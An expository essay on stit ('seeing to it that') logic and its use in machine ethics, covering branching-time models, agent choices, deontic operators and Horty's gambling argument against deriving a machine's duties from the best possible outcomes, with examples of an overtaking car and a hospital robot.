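# Stit logic and the ethical evaluation of machines' choices

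## Why machine ethics needs a logic of choice

Stit logic is a family of formal logics for reasoning about what agents bring about. The name abbreviates "seeing to it that", and a typical sentence has the form "the agent sees to it that A", where A is any statement. The logic represents each choice open to an agent as the set of courses of events that could still happen if the agent made that choice. Philosophers developed it from the late 1980s onwards to analyse action, ability and obligation. Since 2005 some researchers in artificial intelligence have used it to work out which of a machine's choices are obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

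Machine ethics is the study of how to make artificial agents act, or reason, ethically. It deals with the decisions that an AI system itself makes, whereas laws and guidelines address the people who build and deploy the system. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, by Limarga, Song and colleagues, starts from a question that the philosopher James Moor raised in 2006, whether a machine could hold an explicit representation of ethics and use it to act well. A lift that injures nobody because it has good brakes does not meet Moor's description, but a robot that stores a rule against injuring people, and rules out actions by applying it, might. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, warned that ethics looks deceptively easy to AI researchers because everyone makes ethical decisions daily, and that the field would also need the expertise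 of ethicists.

### The case for writing obligations in logic

Engineers can justify trust in software by testing it or by proving something about its behaviour. Tests give only inductive support, so a hospital robot may pass every trial and still do something terrible once it is working on a ward. A proof rules that out, provided its premises are true. For this reason, in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) propose that robots perform only actions that are provably permissible in a deontic logic (a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition) that humans have selected. They also propose that robots perform every action that is obligatory for them, except where obligations tie or conflict.

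The procedure begins with an ethical code in English, such as a hospital's rules about which procedures are allowed in which circumstances. Engineers translate the code into formulas. They add formulas for general truths, for instance that if one moment is later than a second and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third, and formulas for local facts such as the floor plan. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then tries to derive that a given action is permissible. If it succeeds, the action is cleared. A different program may find a counter-model, a situation in which all the premises hold and the conclusion fails, which shows that the premises do not establish that the action is permissible. If the automated search reaches no verdict, the robot stops and people decide. Other researchers use model checking, which tests automatically whether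 a formula is true in a model of the machine's behaviour. All of this can happen before anyone deploys the machine.

Bringsjord and colleagues' second argument is that ethicists already work with declarative statements and inferences between them. A utilitarian assigns numbers to states of affairs, but the claim that someone ought to do something, or may do it, is not itself a number. Somebody has to explain how to get from the numbers to the claim, and a logic is a natural place to state that explanation.

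The argument from proof seems strongest where a mistake would be grave and the domain is small enough to describe. But a proof's conclusion is only as certain as its premises. If the floor plan is out of date, or someone has put a dangerous procedure on the permitted list, the prover will validly derive a false conclusion, and only observing the real ward will reveal the mistake. Bringsjord and colleagues do not claim that every other approach must fail, and they concede that theirs is useless where people cannot formulate an ethical code. They are fairly unconcerned about computing time, guessing that a complete theory for a robot's domain would contain no more than four million formulas.

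The argument so far does not favour stit, because any deontic logic with a proof system would support it. An engineer still has to choose one, and the obvious candidate is the oldest and simplest.

### Possible worlds and ideal worlds

That candidate builds on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. A possible world is one complete way things could be, so every statement in the language is either true or false in it. A model consists of a set of possible worlds and a record of which basic statements are true in which worlds. "Necessarily A" is true when A is true in every world of the model, and "possibly A" is true when A is true in at least one. Each statement corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true, so logicians can treat "and", "or" and "not" as operations on these sets.

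According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, twentieth-century work on modal logic prompted the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright to write his 1951 paper on obligation. The system that grew out of that paper is now called standard deontic logic. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) sets it out in full. In a model, each world has certain worlds as its ideal alternatives. The formula OA, read "it ought to be that A", is true at a world when A is true in all of its ideal alternatives. A is forbidden when its negation is obligatory, and permitted when it is not forbidden, meaning that A is true in at least one ideal alternative.

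Every world must have at least one ideal alternative, so A and not-A can never both be obligatory, because both would then have to be true in the same ideal world. If it ought to be that A implies B, and it ought to be that A, then it ought to be that B. Every theorem of the logic is also obligatory, since theorems are true in all worlds, including the ideal ones.

The system is elegant, and it misfires in well-known ways. Take the statement that you ought to post a letter. In every world where you post it, you post it or burn it, so it follows that you ought to post it or burn it. More troubling for robotics is a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, and which Bringsjord and colleagues retell with a surgeon:

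1. It ought to be that Jones performs a lifesaving operation.
2. It ought to be that, if he performs it, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. He does not perform it.

The four sentences describe a plausible situation, but 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to, and the logic does not allow both. Other translations of the sentences avoid the contradiction only by making one of them redundant. Bringsjord and colleagues list this problem first among the threats to their own programme, because robots will work beside people who do not always do what they should.

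One response is to replace the division into ideal and non-ideal worlds with a ranking from better to worse. A logician can then ask what holds in the best of the worlds where Jones does not operate, which makes the four sentences consistent. But as Pigozzi and van der Torre point out, it no longer follows from the conditional obligation and Jones's failure to operate that he ought to keep quiet. Even a fine-grained ranking also still evaluates worlds rather than choices.

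### Who is to act

Bringsjord and colleagues imagine an intensive care unit where one of two robots looks after a patient in severe pain. We might say of this case, "It ought to be that the patient receives pain medication." Suppose the model has three worlds. In the first the robot gives the medication, in the second a nurse gives it, and in the third nobody does. If the first two worlds are the ideal ones, the sentence is true, because the patient receives medication in both.

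But the robot is not obligated to give the medication, because in some ideal world it does not. The same is true of the nurse. So the patient ought to receive medication, but no one is obligated to provide it. Bringsjord and colleagues describe the problem by saying that "there is no agent in the picture".

Standard deontic logic also leaves out ability. If the medicine cupboard is locked and the robot has no key, "It ought to be that the patient gets the medication" is still true as long as the patient gets it in all ideal worlds, and the logic has no way to require that the robot be able to bring about one of those worlds. Adding the agent, as in "It ought to be that the robot gives the medication," specifies who should act but doesn't change the test for truth. The sentence is true if the robot gives the medication in all ideal worlds, whether or not anything the robot can do would lead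 to one of them. To formalise what an agent ought to do, a logic needs some way to represent what that agent can choose.

Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces the wish for such a logic back to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something be so or not be so. In 1957 the Swedish logician Stig Kanger wrote down the form "Ought(Y sees to it that …)" but did not comment on the words inside the brackets. In 1969 Brian Chellas gave what Belnap thinks was the first explicit semantics, in which an agent sees to it that A when A is true in all the worlds under the agent's control. Chellas did not explain what it is for a world to be under someone's control. He later returned to this operator in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency* to examine the theory that Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff had meanwhile put forward.

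Belnap and Perloff introduced their own operator and the name "stit" in 1988, according to *Stit and the language of agency* (1991). They replaced bare control with a branching tree of possible futures, in which an agent's choice narrows down the branches. They also proposed, as Herzig, Lorini and Troquard put it in *Action theories* (2018), that every sentence that credits an agent with an action can be rewritten as "the agent sees to it that A", for some A.

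This went against the prevailing approach in the philosophy of action, due largely to Donald Davidson, which treated actions as events and described them in ordinary first-order logic. Belnap objected that Davidson had tried to explain what action sentences mean but had left aside the longer sentences that contain them, such as "Jones refrained from buttering the toast" or an order to butter it. He thought that treating actions as events was poorly suited to these longer sentences, in part because "propositions and sentences have negations, but actions and events do not". The objection matters for ethics, where one constantly needs to state that an agent ought to refrain from something. If "the robot sees to it that the life support is off" is a statement, one can negate it, forbid it, or place it within the scope of another agent's action.

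John Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) combined stit with deontic logic, so that what an agent ought to do depends on the choices available to that agent. Yuko Murakami axiomatised the logic in 2004 and showed that a computer can in principle decide whether any given formula is a theorem. *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, by Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, suggested applying mechanised proofs in Horty's logic to robots. The paper was part of an American Association for Artificial Intelligence symposium, AAAI (2005), that also included a design for a utilitarian mobile robot.

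Stit is one of several formal methods in current use. Limarga and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper in the situation calculus, which names individual actions and lists the conditions under which each is possible and the facts it changes. Stit does not represent the means by which a result is brought about. As Herzig and colleagues explain, it can express that someone brings it about that a computer is on, but not that they do so by pressing the power button. SLEEC (short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) is closer to engineering practice. Scallan (2026), in *Don’t fear, the machine ethicists are here*, describes it as a way of turning people's expectations of autonomous systems into precise rules that someone can check. Radu Calinescu of the University of York presented it in Manchester on 2 November 2026, in the tutorial of the Third International Workshop on Formal Ethical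 Agents and Robots. The workshop invited work on logics for ethics and on the specification and verification of ethical behaviour (FEAR 2026). The community is small but growing; Louise Dennis, the workshop's programme chair, recalled about five people at the first one. Other researchers would rather let ethical behaviour emerge from the bottom up, and the *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* (2026) describes a meeting between them and the formalists in Singapore in January 2026.

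### Outcomes or choices

The paper by Limarga and colleagues also gives an example of judging by outcomes. A robot in a burning building can extinguish the fire, evacuate the employees or call the fire department, in any order. If the only thing of value is the number of employees who end up uninjured, their utilitarian principle permits five plans. All five begin with evacuation, and in one of them the robot does nothing else. The principle also satisfies a property they call consequential equivalence, which means that two plans that end in the same state have the same ethical status. Plans can be judged by their end states here because each plan has exactly one.

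Many choices are not like that. Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow vehicle and can overtake, wait or reverse. Another car may or may not be coming the other way, and the choosing car has no say in the matter. The numbers give the value of each course of events:

| Choice | Road is clear | Another car comes |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 10 | 0 |
| Wait | 7 | 7 |
| Reverse | 5 | 3 |

Overtaking can lead to different outcomes, so no single outcome can determine its ethical status. Someone who judges outcomes will find the best course of events, worth 10, and note that the car overtakes in it. Judging choices requires comparing whole rows, to decide whether a choice that could lead to either 10 or 0 is better or worse than one that guarantees 7. The two methods may disagree about what the car ought to do, so anyone who writes obligations for a machine has to decide whether to assign ethical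 status to outcomes or to choices.

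## How a choice becomes a set of possible worlds

In stit logic, a history is one complete course of events, and the car's choice to overtake is the set of histories in which it overtakes. To state this precisely, a logician needs a model of time in which the future is open and a way to place agents in that model.

### Moments and histories

The model starts from a set of moments, some earlier than others. Each moment is a snapshot of the entire world at an instant. If two different moments both come before a third, one of them comes before the other, so the past of any moment is a single line. The future may fork. The moments therefore form a tree, and a history is a path through the tree that can't be extended by adding another moment.

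Belnap, Perloff and Xu admit that the moment is "a Newtonian idea" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time*). It requires an instant that spans the whole universe, which relativity does not allow. They keep it as an approximation, and the error is negligible for two cars on the same road.

While the car waits behind the slow vehicle, the statement that it will be in a collision today is true on some histories through that moment and false on others. Belnap, following the logician Richmond Thomason, therefore treats truth as relative to a moment and a history together. A statement is settled at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment. It is settled that the car set out this morning and that 2 + 2 = 4, but not that the car will be in a collision. The histories on which the collision statement is true form a set, which corresponds to a set of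 possible worlds in ordinary modal logic.

### Dividing the histories among choices

For each agent and each moment, a choice function divides the histories through that moment into sets that do not overlap and that together include all of them. This division is a partition, and each set in it is one choice open to the agent. Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, points out that this means no choice is empty and every possible outcome belongs to exactly one choice of each agent. So the history that unfolds determines what every agent chose at each moment along it.

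An agent may have only one choice, which contains all the histories. Belnap calls such a choice vacuous and suggests that most of us may be in this position most of the time, and certainly when we are asleep.

One of the two constraints on choice functions is "no choice between undivided histories". Two histories are undivided at a moment if they both pass through it and share some later moment, and no choice at that moment may include one and exclude the other. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) models a car behind a slower one, which can stay in its lane or pull out into the opposite lane to pass. If it pulls out, it then has a second choice, to return to its lane or to stay in the opposite lane and crash. The histories in which it returns and crashes are undivided at the first choice, so the choice to pull out must include both. A plan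 therefore has to appear in the model as a series of choices, each at its own moment. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) explains that the constraint also helps to keep the model a tree.

The other constraint is independence of agents, which requires any combination of available choices, one for each agent, to have at least one history in common. Belnap calls this "Something Happens". It rules out models in which one agent's choice deprives another agent of an option at the same moment. For example, if the oncoming driver can drive on, she can do so whatever the car chooses at that moment.

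### The overtaking example in full

At the moment when the car can overtake, wait or reverse, the oncoming driver can stay away or drive on. Independence requires at least one history for each of the six combinations, and the example has exactly one for each:

| History | The car | The oncoming driver | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | overtakes | stays away | 10 |
| h2 | overtakes | drives on | 0 |
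| h3 | waits | stays away | 7 |
| h4 | waits | drives on | 7 |
| h5 | reverses | stays away | 5 |
| h6 | reverses | drives on | 3 |

The car's choices are the sets {h1, h2}, {h3, h4} and {h5, h6}. The oncoming driver's choices divide the same six histories into {h1, h3, h5} and {h2, h4, h6}. If the car overtakes and she stays away, the only history in both choices is h1.

Using a single history for each combination is a simplification. Stit allows chance to leave several histories open after everyone has chosen, for example if the road might be icy. Bentzen notes that mainstream game theory instead assumes that the players' combined choices determine a unique outcome.

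The values do not affect what the car can do. They start to matter when a rule turns them into obligations, and they make this case harder than the one Shea-Blymyer and Abbas modelled. In that case, every history on which the car stays in its lane ranks above every history on which it pulls out, because pulling out risks a head-on collision. In this case, the best history is one on which the car overtakes.

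### What the car can see to

Consider the sentence "the car will change lanes". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that it could be true because the car hits a slippery patch, so it does not tell us whether the car did anything. The Chellas stit, written cstit, supplies the missing part. At a moment on a history h, an agent sees to it that A if A is true on every history in the choice that contains h. In symbols, with |A| for the set of histories on which A is true, the condition is

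Choice(h) ⊆ |A|.

The agent need not determine everything that happens, as long as whatever remains open makes no difference to A.

Suppose that the cars collide on h2 and on no other history. Checking what the car can see to is then a matter of comparing sets:

| Statement | True on | Choices by which the car guarantees it |
|---|---|---|
| The cars do not collide | h1, h3, h4, h5, h6 | wait, reverse |
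| The value is at least 7 | h1, h3, h4 | wait |
| The car passes the slow vehicle without a collision | h1 | none |
| The oncoming driver stays away | h1, h3, h5 | none |
| The car starts out behind a slow vehicle | all six | overtake, wait, reverse |

On h1 there is no collision, but the car did not see to it that there was none, because its choice also contained h2, where there is a collision. The oncoming driver did see to it, because there is no collision on any history on which she stays away. On h3 the car and the driver each see to it separately that there is no collision. The car cannot see to it that there is a collision, because overtaking might go well. So anyone who blames the car for the crash on h2 must do so on grounds other than that the car saw to it.

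A safe pass is possible, but none of the car's choices guarantees it. The two agents could guarantee it together. In *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning*, Lorini (2013) represents a joint choice as the set of histories that the individual choices have in common. Overtaking and staying away have only h1 in common, and the pass is safe in h1.

Standard deontic logic could not express this gap between what can happen and what an agent can ensure. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) illustrates it with an eclipse of the moon, which may be possible although nobody can bring one about. In stit, an agent can see to it that A if at least one of the agent's choices lies wholly within |A|. The hospital robot without a key to the medicine cupboard has no choice that lies wholly within the set of histories on which it gives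 the patient the medication, even if there are other histories on which somebody else does.

### Settled facts and the deliberative stit

The last row of the table is odd because, whatever the car does, it counts as seeing to it that it started out behind a slow vehicle. By the same test, the car sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4, since arithmetical truths hold on all histories and every choice therefore lies within the set of histories on which they hold. A sleeping passenger whose only choice is vacuous also sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4.

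The deliberative stit, written dstit, removes these cases. It requires that the agent's choice guarantee A, and adds the condition that A be false on at least one history through the moment. Nobody deliberatively sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4, because that is true on every history. The added condition also excludes ordinary facts that are already settled, such as the slow vehicle's presence. "Deliberative" here means only that A could still have turned out false, not that anyone has deliberated.

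Belnap and Perloff's original operator had a similar condition, but it concerned an earlier choice. A had to hold now because of that choice, and might have failed to hold now if the choice had been different. Herzig and colleagues recount that Horty and Belnap simplified this by moving the choice to the present moment. Belnap credits the philosopher Franz von Kutschera with reaching the deliberative version in 1986.

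The difference matters for machines in an emergency. Suppose a car can no longer avoid a collision. Under the Chellas stit, the car sees to it that it crashes, even if it is braking as hard as it can, whereas under the deliberative stit it does not, because every history contains a crash. Belnap gives another example, in which you see to it that an injured man is bandaged but do not thereby see to it that he is injured. The Chellas stit implies that you see to both, since an agent who sees to "A and B" also sees to A. Under the deliberative stit, this inference fails whenever A is settled, as the man's injury is.

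Logicians still use the Chellas stit constantly, because its logic is simpler. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) explains how to define each operator from the other, so they lose no expressive power by using it. An agent deliberatively sees to it that A exactly when both the agent sees to it that A and A is not settled. An agent sees to it that A exactly when either the agent deliberatively sees to it that A or A is settled.

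The deliberative stit also gives a workable account of refraining, which Belnap thought the theory of actions as events handled badly. To refrain from A is to deliberatively see to it that one does not deliberatively see to it that A. On h3 the car refrains from overtaking, since it waits and could have overtaken. It does not refrain from making the oncoming driver stay away, because it never had a choice that would have ensured this. Belnap makes the same point with the moon. You did not see to it that the moon hung high last night, but you did not refrain from doing so either. Refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, according to both Herzig and colleagues and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas.

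### The version without time

Most of what this section has said about the car concerns a single moment, so it doesn't need the tree. In a simpler model, six possible worlds, w1 to w6, replace the six histories, and each agent has a relation between worlds. The car's relation links two worlds when they belong to the same choice of the car, so it links w1 with w2, w3 with w4, w5 with w6, and every world with itself. A relation that sorts things into non-overlapping groups in this way is an equivalence relation, and the groups are its equivalence classes. The oncoming driver's relation has two classes, one for staying away and one for driving on.

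The car sees to it that A at a world if A is true at every world that the car's relation links to that world. A is settled if it is true at all six worlds. Independence requires that, for any worlds u and v, there is a world that the car's relation links to u and the driver's relation links to v. If u is w2, where the car overtakes, and v is w3, where the driver stays away, that world is w1.

As long as the language cannot mention past or future, dropping the tree changes none of the theorems. *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) explains that basic stit logic is complete both for these simpler models and for models with time. Van Berkel and Lyon want proofs about autonomous machines that people can check and understand, and simple models make proof systems easier to design. However, the timeless language cannot express the ban on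 choosing between undivided histories. Lorini restores time by adding a relation from each world to the worlds in its future. Exactly one history then runs through each world, so a choice can be represented equally well as a set of worlds or a set of histories.

### Choices in a deterministic machine

If the car's software always produces the same output from the same input, it may seem wrong to credit the car with three choices. On this view, two of the three were never possible. Belnap did not want to count programs as agents. He left computer scientists' logics of programs out of his history partly because they use a sense of action so broad that it also covers starter motors, and he suggested that running a program is better seen as something an agent can see to. He also recalled asking a well-known computer scientist after a lecture whether "agent" was more than an idle metaphor, and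 the man was aghast that he needed to ask.

Bentzen considers a sceptic who suspects that some function determines which of the available choices the agent makes, so that the agent is not free. He thinks nobody could be free in a deterministic universe, but he replies that the objection misunderstands formal modelling, which is meant to represent the assumption that agents are free, not to prove it. He adds that the same models might represent artificial, determined agents equally well. He considers this beside the point, but it is arguably the most useful part of his reply for machine ethics.

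Engineering practice gives a reason to take it seriously. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas generate their tree from a non-deterministic automaton, a diagram of the situations a system can be in and the actions that lead from one to another, where the same action may lead to any of several situations. The designer uses the tree to work out the system's obligations, and a control engineer then builds a controller to meet them. The choices in the tree are therefore those the system has before the controller is fixed. A deterministic controller selects one of these choices, and we can sensibly ask whether it is the right one. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies the same kind of stit model, including independence, to agents that learn from reward.

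If the engineer instead puts the finished controller into the model, and that controller always waits in this situation, only h3 and h4 remain. The car then has a single vacuous choice and deliberatively sees to nothing. Whether a machine has choices thus depends on what the modeller holds fixed. That seems acceptable for judging whether a design is good, but it is much less helpful for blaming the machine. Bentzen says that his concepts of responsibility work best for agents who are free and accountable.

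### Agents that react to each other

Bentzen calls independence "rather strong" and advises readers who find a result puzzling to check whether it depends on this assumption. The assumption looks plainly false on a road, since drivers constantly respond to one another. Herzig and colleagues give a case where it fails even though neither person reacts to the other. Two people stand at a door too narrow for both. Each can go through if the other does nothing, but they cannot go through together, so no history contains both actions.

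They answer that independence is reasonable for choosing or trying, but less so for acting. Both people can try to go through the door, and there is a history on which they both try and get stuck. In the overtaking example, "overtake" must likewise mean "pull out to overtake", which the car can do whether or not the road is clear. If it meant "get past safely", the car could not overtake while the oncoming driver drove on, and h2 would not exist.

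Reactions need a different remedy because they take time, and independence applies only to choices at the same moment. If a bend hides the car from the oncoming driver, the modeller can naturally treat the two choices as simultaneous. If she can see the car pull out, the modeller should add a later moment at which she brakes or keeps going. The car's choice may affect which options she has by then, but as long as she has both, pulling out does not see to it that she brakes.

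The independence assumption still implies that, in stit, one agent can make another see to something at the same moment only if it was going to be true anyway. Suppose that the car, by its choice, sees to it that the driver sees to it that A, both at the same moment. Then she sees to it that A on every history in the car's choice. By independence, each of her choices shares at least one history with the car's choice, so A must be true throughout each of her choices. Her choices together contain all the histories, so A was settled all along. Herzig and colleagues concede that this result may seem unfortunate from a common-sense view, although it fits well with game theory, and they report that it is equivalent to independence.

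A rival family, the logic of "bringing it about that", does not assume that agents' choices are independent and can express directly that one agent makes another do something. Its users disagree about whether the first agent then counts as having done it too. Stit can describe one car forcing another to brake only across two moments, with the forcing at one and the braking at the next.

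## What goes wrong when only outcomes are judged

In the overtaking example, the six histories have values and the car has three choices, but nothing yet connects the values to what the car ought to do. The simplest way to connect them is to use the idea behind standard deontic logic, with the best histories in place of the ideal worlds.

### Obligation as truth on the best histories

If only finitely many histories pass through a moment, at least one of them has the highest value. At that moment it ought to be that A when A is true on every history with the highest value. In symbols, with Best for the set of those histories, the condition is

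Best ⊆ |A|.

If there are infinitely many histories, there may be no best one, for instance if they have the values 1, 2, 3 and so on. Pigozzi and van der Torre give a condition that also covers this case. It requires that there be some history through the moment such that A is true on every history at least as good as that one. The overtaking example has finitely many histories, so the simpler condition is enough.

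The best history is h1, worth 10, in which the car overtakes and the oncoming driver stays away. So it ought to be that the driver stays away, that the cars do not collide and that the car gets past. Philosophers call an obligation like this, which does not give anyone a task, an ought-to-be. An ought-to-do concerns what a particular agent should do. Pigozzi and van der Torre remark that we may prefer sunshine to rain without thinking that the sun should shine.

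The rule has one clear advantage over standard deontic logic. It considers only histories that are still open, so what ought to be can change over time. *Session 10* (2019), a set of course notes on stit and obligation, illustrates this with Anne, who ought to fly to her aunt and ought to call if she does not go. Before Anne decides, the best history is one on which she flies. Once she has failed to go, the best history still open is one on which she calls. The two obligations do not conflict because they hold at different moments. This solves Chisholm's puzzle, at least in versions where the second duty arises after someone has breached the first.

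The restriction to open histories also creates a problem. In *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of Horty's book, McNamara points out that it is already settled that some children will die of starvation, and yet this ought not to be. The rule implies that it ought to be, since anything settled is true on all open histories and therefore on the best of them. This matters less for an agent deciding what to do than for someone judging the world, because no choice could change what is settled.

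### Putting the agent inside the obligation

Suppose Albert is an athlete who can do his best or settle for less. *Session 10* gives his prospects these values:

| Albert's choice | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Does his best | Wins the medal | 8 |
| Does his best | Performs well but does not win | 5 |
| Settles for less | Does not win | 2 |

It ought to be that Albert wins, because he wins on the only best history. But if we turned this directly into a duty, Albert would have a duty to win, even though nothing he can do guarantees that he will. Likewise, it ought to be that the car passes safely, but nothing it can do guarantees that it will.

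The obvious repair is to put the agent inside the obligation. On the Meinong-Chisholm analysis, which Horty named after the philosophers Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm, an agent ought to see to it that A just when it ought to be that the agent sees to it that A. Spelled out with the Chellas stit, this requires that, for every best history h,

Choice(h) ⊆ |A|.

The choice Albert makes on the history where he wins also contains the history where he performs well and loses. He therefore does not see to it that he wins, so the analysis gives him no duty to win. He does see to it that he does his best, so he ought to do his best, and both results seem right.

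Unlike standard deontic logic, the analysis also links duty to ability. If it ought to be that the robot sees to it that the patient gets the medication, then on each of the best histories the robot makes a choice that guarantees this. Those histories are still possible, so the robot has such a choice now. A robot without a key to the medicine cupboard does not have such a choice, so it has no duty to see to it that the patient gets the medication.

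Peter Geach objected to the analysis with an example about dancing. Necessarily, Fred dances with Ginger if and only if Ginger dances with Fred, so it seems to follow that Fred ought to dance with Ginger if and only if she ought to dance with him. According to McNamara, Horty replies that we must distinguish the statements that they dance together, that Fred sees to it that they dance, and that Ginger sees to it that they dance. Dancing together is symmetrical, but Fred need not see to it whenever Ginger does. McNamara finds the example strained, because if Ginger can refuse, none of Fred's choices guarantees a dance, and in Horty's model neither of them can refuse. The complaint is fair, but Geach's objection still fails because it conflates the three statements.

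Albert's case may be misleadingly easy for the analysis, because even if he does his best and loses, the result is worth 5, more than the 2 he gets by holding back. Now suppose an all-out effort without a win would leave him injured, so that this history is worth 1. The best history has not changed, so under the analysis he still ought to do his best, however bad the injury.

### The gambling problem

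In *Agency and deontic logic*, Horty (2001) argues that the Meinong-Chisholm analysis is mistaken. In his central example, an agent has $5 and can gamble it or keep it. If she gambles, she ends up with $10 if she wins and nothing if she loses. The example assumes that money is the only thing of value and leaves the odds open.

| Choice | She would win | She would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10 | 0 |
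| Refrain | 5 | 5 |

The Meinong-Chisholm analysis then leads to a duty in four steps:

1. The best history is the one on which she gambles and wins.
2. On that history she sees to it that she gambles, because she gambles on every history in the choice she has made.
3. No other history is as good, so it ought to be that she sees to it that she gambles.
4. Therefore she ought to gamble.

Most people would reject the conclusion, but that does not commit them to thinking that she ought to keep her money. Pigozzi and van der Torre argue that, without the odds, nothing in the description makes one choice better than the other. An adventurous person will prefer the gamble, but that preference reflects their temperament and does not make gambling the better choice. A satisfactory logic should therefore give the agent neither a duty to gamble nor a duty to refrain.

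Bartha (2002), in another review of the book, *Agency and Deontic Logic*, finds it "doubly strange" that the duty to gamble follows whatever the probabilities are. With a fair coin, gambling leaves her with $5 on average, the same as refraining, so the duty might seem merely arbitrary. But every step of the derivation still holds if the coin is replaced with a lottery that she wins once in a million times. The size of the loss doesn't matter either. In the version in *Session 10*, the agent ends up at −20 if she gambles and loses and at 5 if she refrains, and she still ought to gamble.

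Two simple fixes do not remove the unwanted duty to gamble. The first uses the deliberative stit, which excludes what is already settled. Whether the agent gambles is not settled, so on the best history she still deliberatively sees to it that she gambles. The second restricts obligations to matters the agent controls, which Pigozzi and van der Torre suggest as a possible way to deal with the sun example. Although she has no control over whether she wins, she has complete control over whether she gambles, so the restriction does not exclude the duty.

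On this analysis, something is obligatory exactly when every choice that contains a best history guarantees it. A choice contains a best history exactly when its highest value equals the highest value available anywhere. The trouble arises because the analysis in effect ranks choices by their highest value and disregards everything else they contain. It compares gambling with refraining by comparing 10 with 5, and ignores the possibility that gambling yields 0.

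According to Pigozzi and van der Torre, the problem is that an ought-to-be concerns the best histories, whereas an ought-to-do should concern the best actions. An action with an uncertain result corresponds to a set of histories, so ranking actions requires extending the ranking of single histories to sets of histories. The Meinong-Chisholm analysis does this implicitly, in the most optimistic way possible.

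### The car's supposed duty to overtake

The overtaking example has the same structure, with another driver in place of the coin. The only best history is h1, and the car's choice on h1 is {h1, h2}. The car overtakes on both histories, so it sees to it that it overtakes, and by the Meinong-Chisholm analysis it ought to do so. It waits on neither history, so it also ought to see to it that it does not wait. The analysis therefore requires the car to take the risk and forbids waiting, the only choice that guarantees a value of 7.

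Suppose that another car comes nine times out of ten. Overtaking is then worth 1 on average and waiting is worth 7, but the car still ought to overtake. This holds even if we lower the value of the collision from 0 to minus one million. If instead we lower the value of a safe pass from 10 to 6, the best histories become h3 and h4, and the car ought to wait. A small change in the value of a safe pass can thus reverse the verdict, but making the collision worse never can. This seems clearly unacceptable for a machine that shares the road with people.

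The analysis has some merit if we consider both drivers together. The oncoming driver stays away on h1, so by the same reasoning she ought to stay away. If each does what the analysis requires, the result is h1, the best history. A planner who controlled both vehicles could sensibly start from the best history and give each vehicle its part in it. But the car's duty to overtake depends on the other driver staying away, and the car neither controls her nor has any assurance that she will do so.

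An example from Bentzen shows that this problem also arises outside betting. Two friends who cannot communicate must each decide whether to go to town. If both go, they meet, and the outcome is worth 3. If both stay at home, it is worth 2, and if only one goes, it is worth 1. The friends want the same thing, and neither wants to take a risk for its own sake. It ought to be that the first friend sees to it that he goes, because he goes on the only best history. Yet Bentzen denies that he ought to go, since he may end up in town alone.

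Bentzen allows that the friends might get closer to a duty to go by reasoning as members of a group, but this helps only if the group has one best plan. If staying at home together were also worth 3, there would be two best histories, and under the analysis each friend may either go or stay. One could then go while the other stayed, so they would miss each other even though both had done something permitted.

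### What the argument refutes

Bartha calls the gambling example completely convincing as an argument against equating the two kinds of ought, but he notes that the gamble is best only from the gambler's point of view. When she wins $5, the bookmaker loses $5. If the bookmaker's interests count equally, all the outcomes are equally good, so gambling is no longer part of every best history and the duty to gamble disappears. Bartha repairs the example by replacing the bet with a decision about whether to allow research that might bring cheap energy to everyone or cause a nuclear disaster. If success would be the best outcome for the world, the analysis makes allowing the research obligatory, no matter how likely the disaster is. The overtaking example does not need this repair as long as its values take account of everyone on the road.

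McNamara raises a more basic doubt about Horty's use of the gambling problem against the Meinong-Chisholm analysis. The rule for ought-to-be implies that whatever is necessary for something that ought to be also ought to be. The gambler cannot win unless she gambles, so if it ought to be that she wins, it ought to be that she gambles. Many philosophers reject this principle because of puzzles such as its implication that if one ought to post a letter, one ought to post it or burn it. McNamara thinks that Horty's argument is in trouble if the principle fails.

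But anyone who gives up the principle must also give up the rule, because the principle follows from it. If A is true on all the best histories, so is everything that A requires. The gambling problem therefore shows that two claims cannot both be true: that what ought to be is what is true on all the best histories, and that an agent ought to do something whenever it ought to be that the agent does it. A philosopher could keep the second claim by adopting a different account of what ought to be, one that does not imply, in either sense, that the agent ought to gamble. Horty concludes that the second claim is mistaken, but the example alone does not quite establish that. The weaker conclusion is enough to show that an engineer cannot derive a machine's duties by finding the best possible worlds and checking what the machine does in them.

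Statements about what ought to be the case are still useful. A road authority has good reason to put up a mirror at the bend because the car ought to get past safely, even though the car can't guarantee a safe pass. Van Berkel and Lyon use separate operators for the two notions in their logics. They read one as "it ought to be the case for agent i that" and a stronger one as "agent i ought to see to it that".

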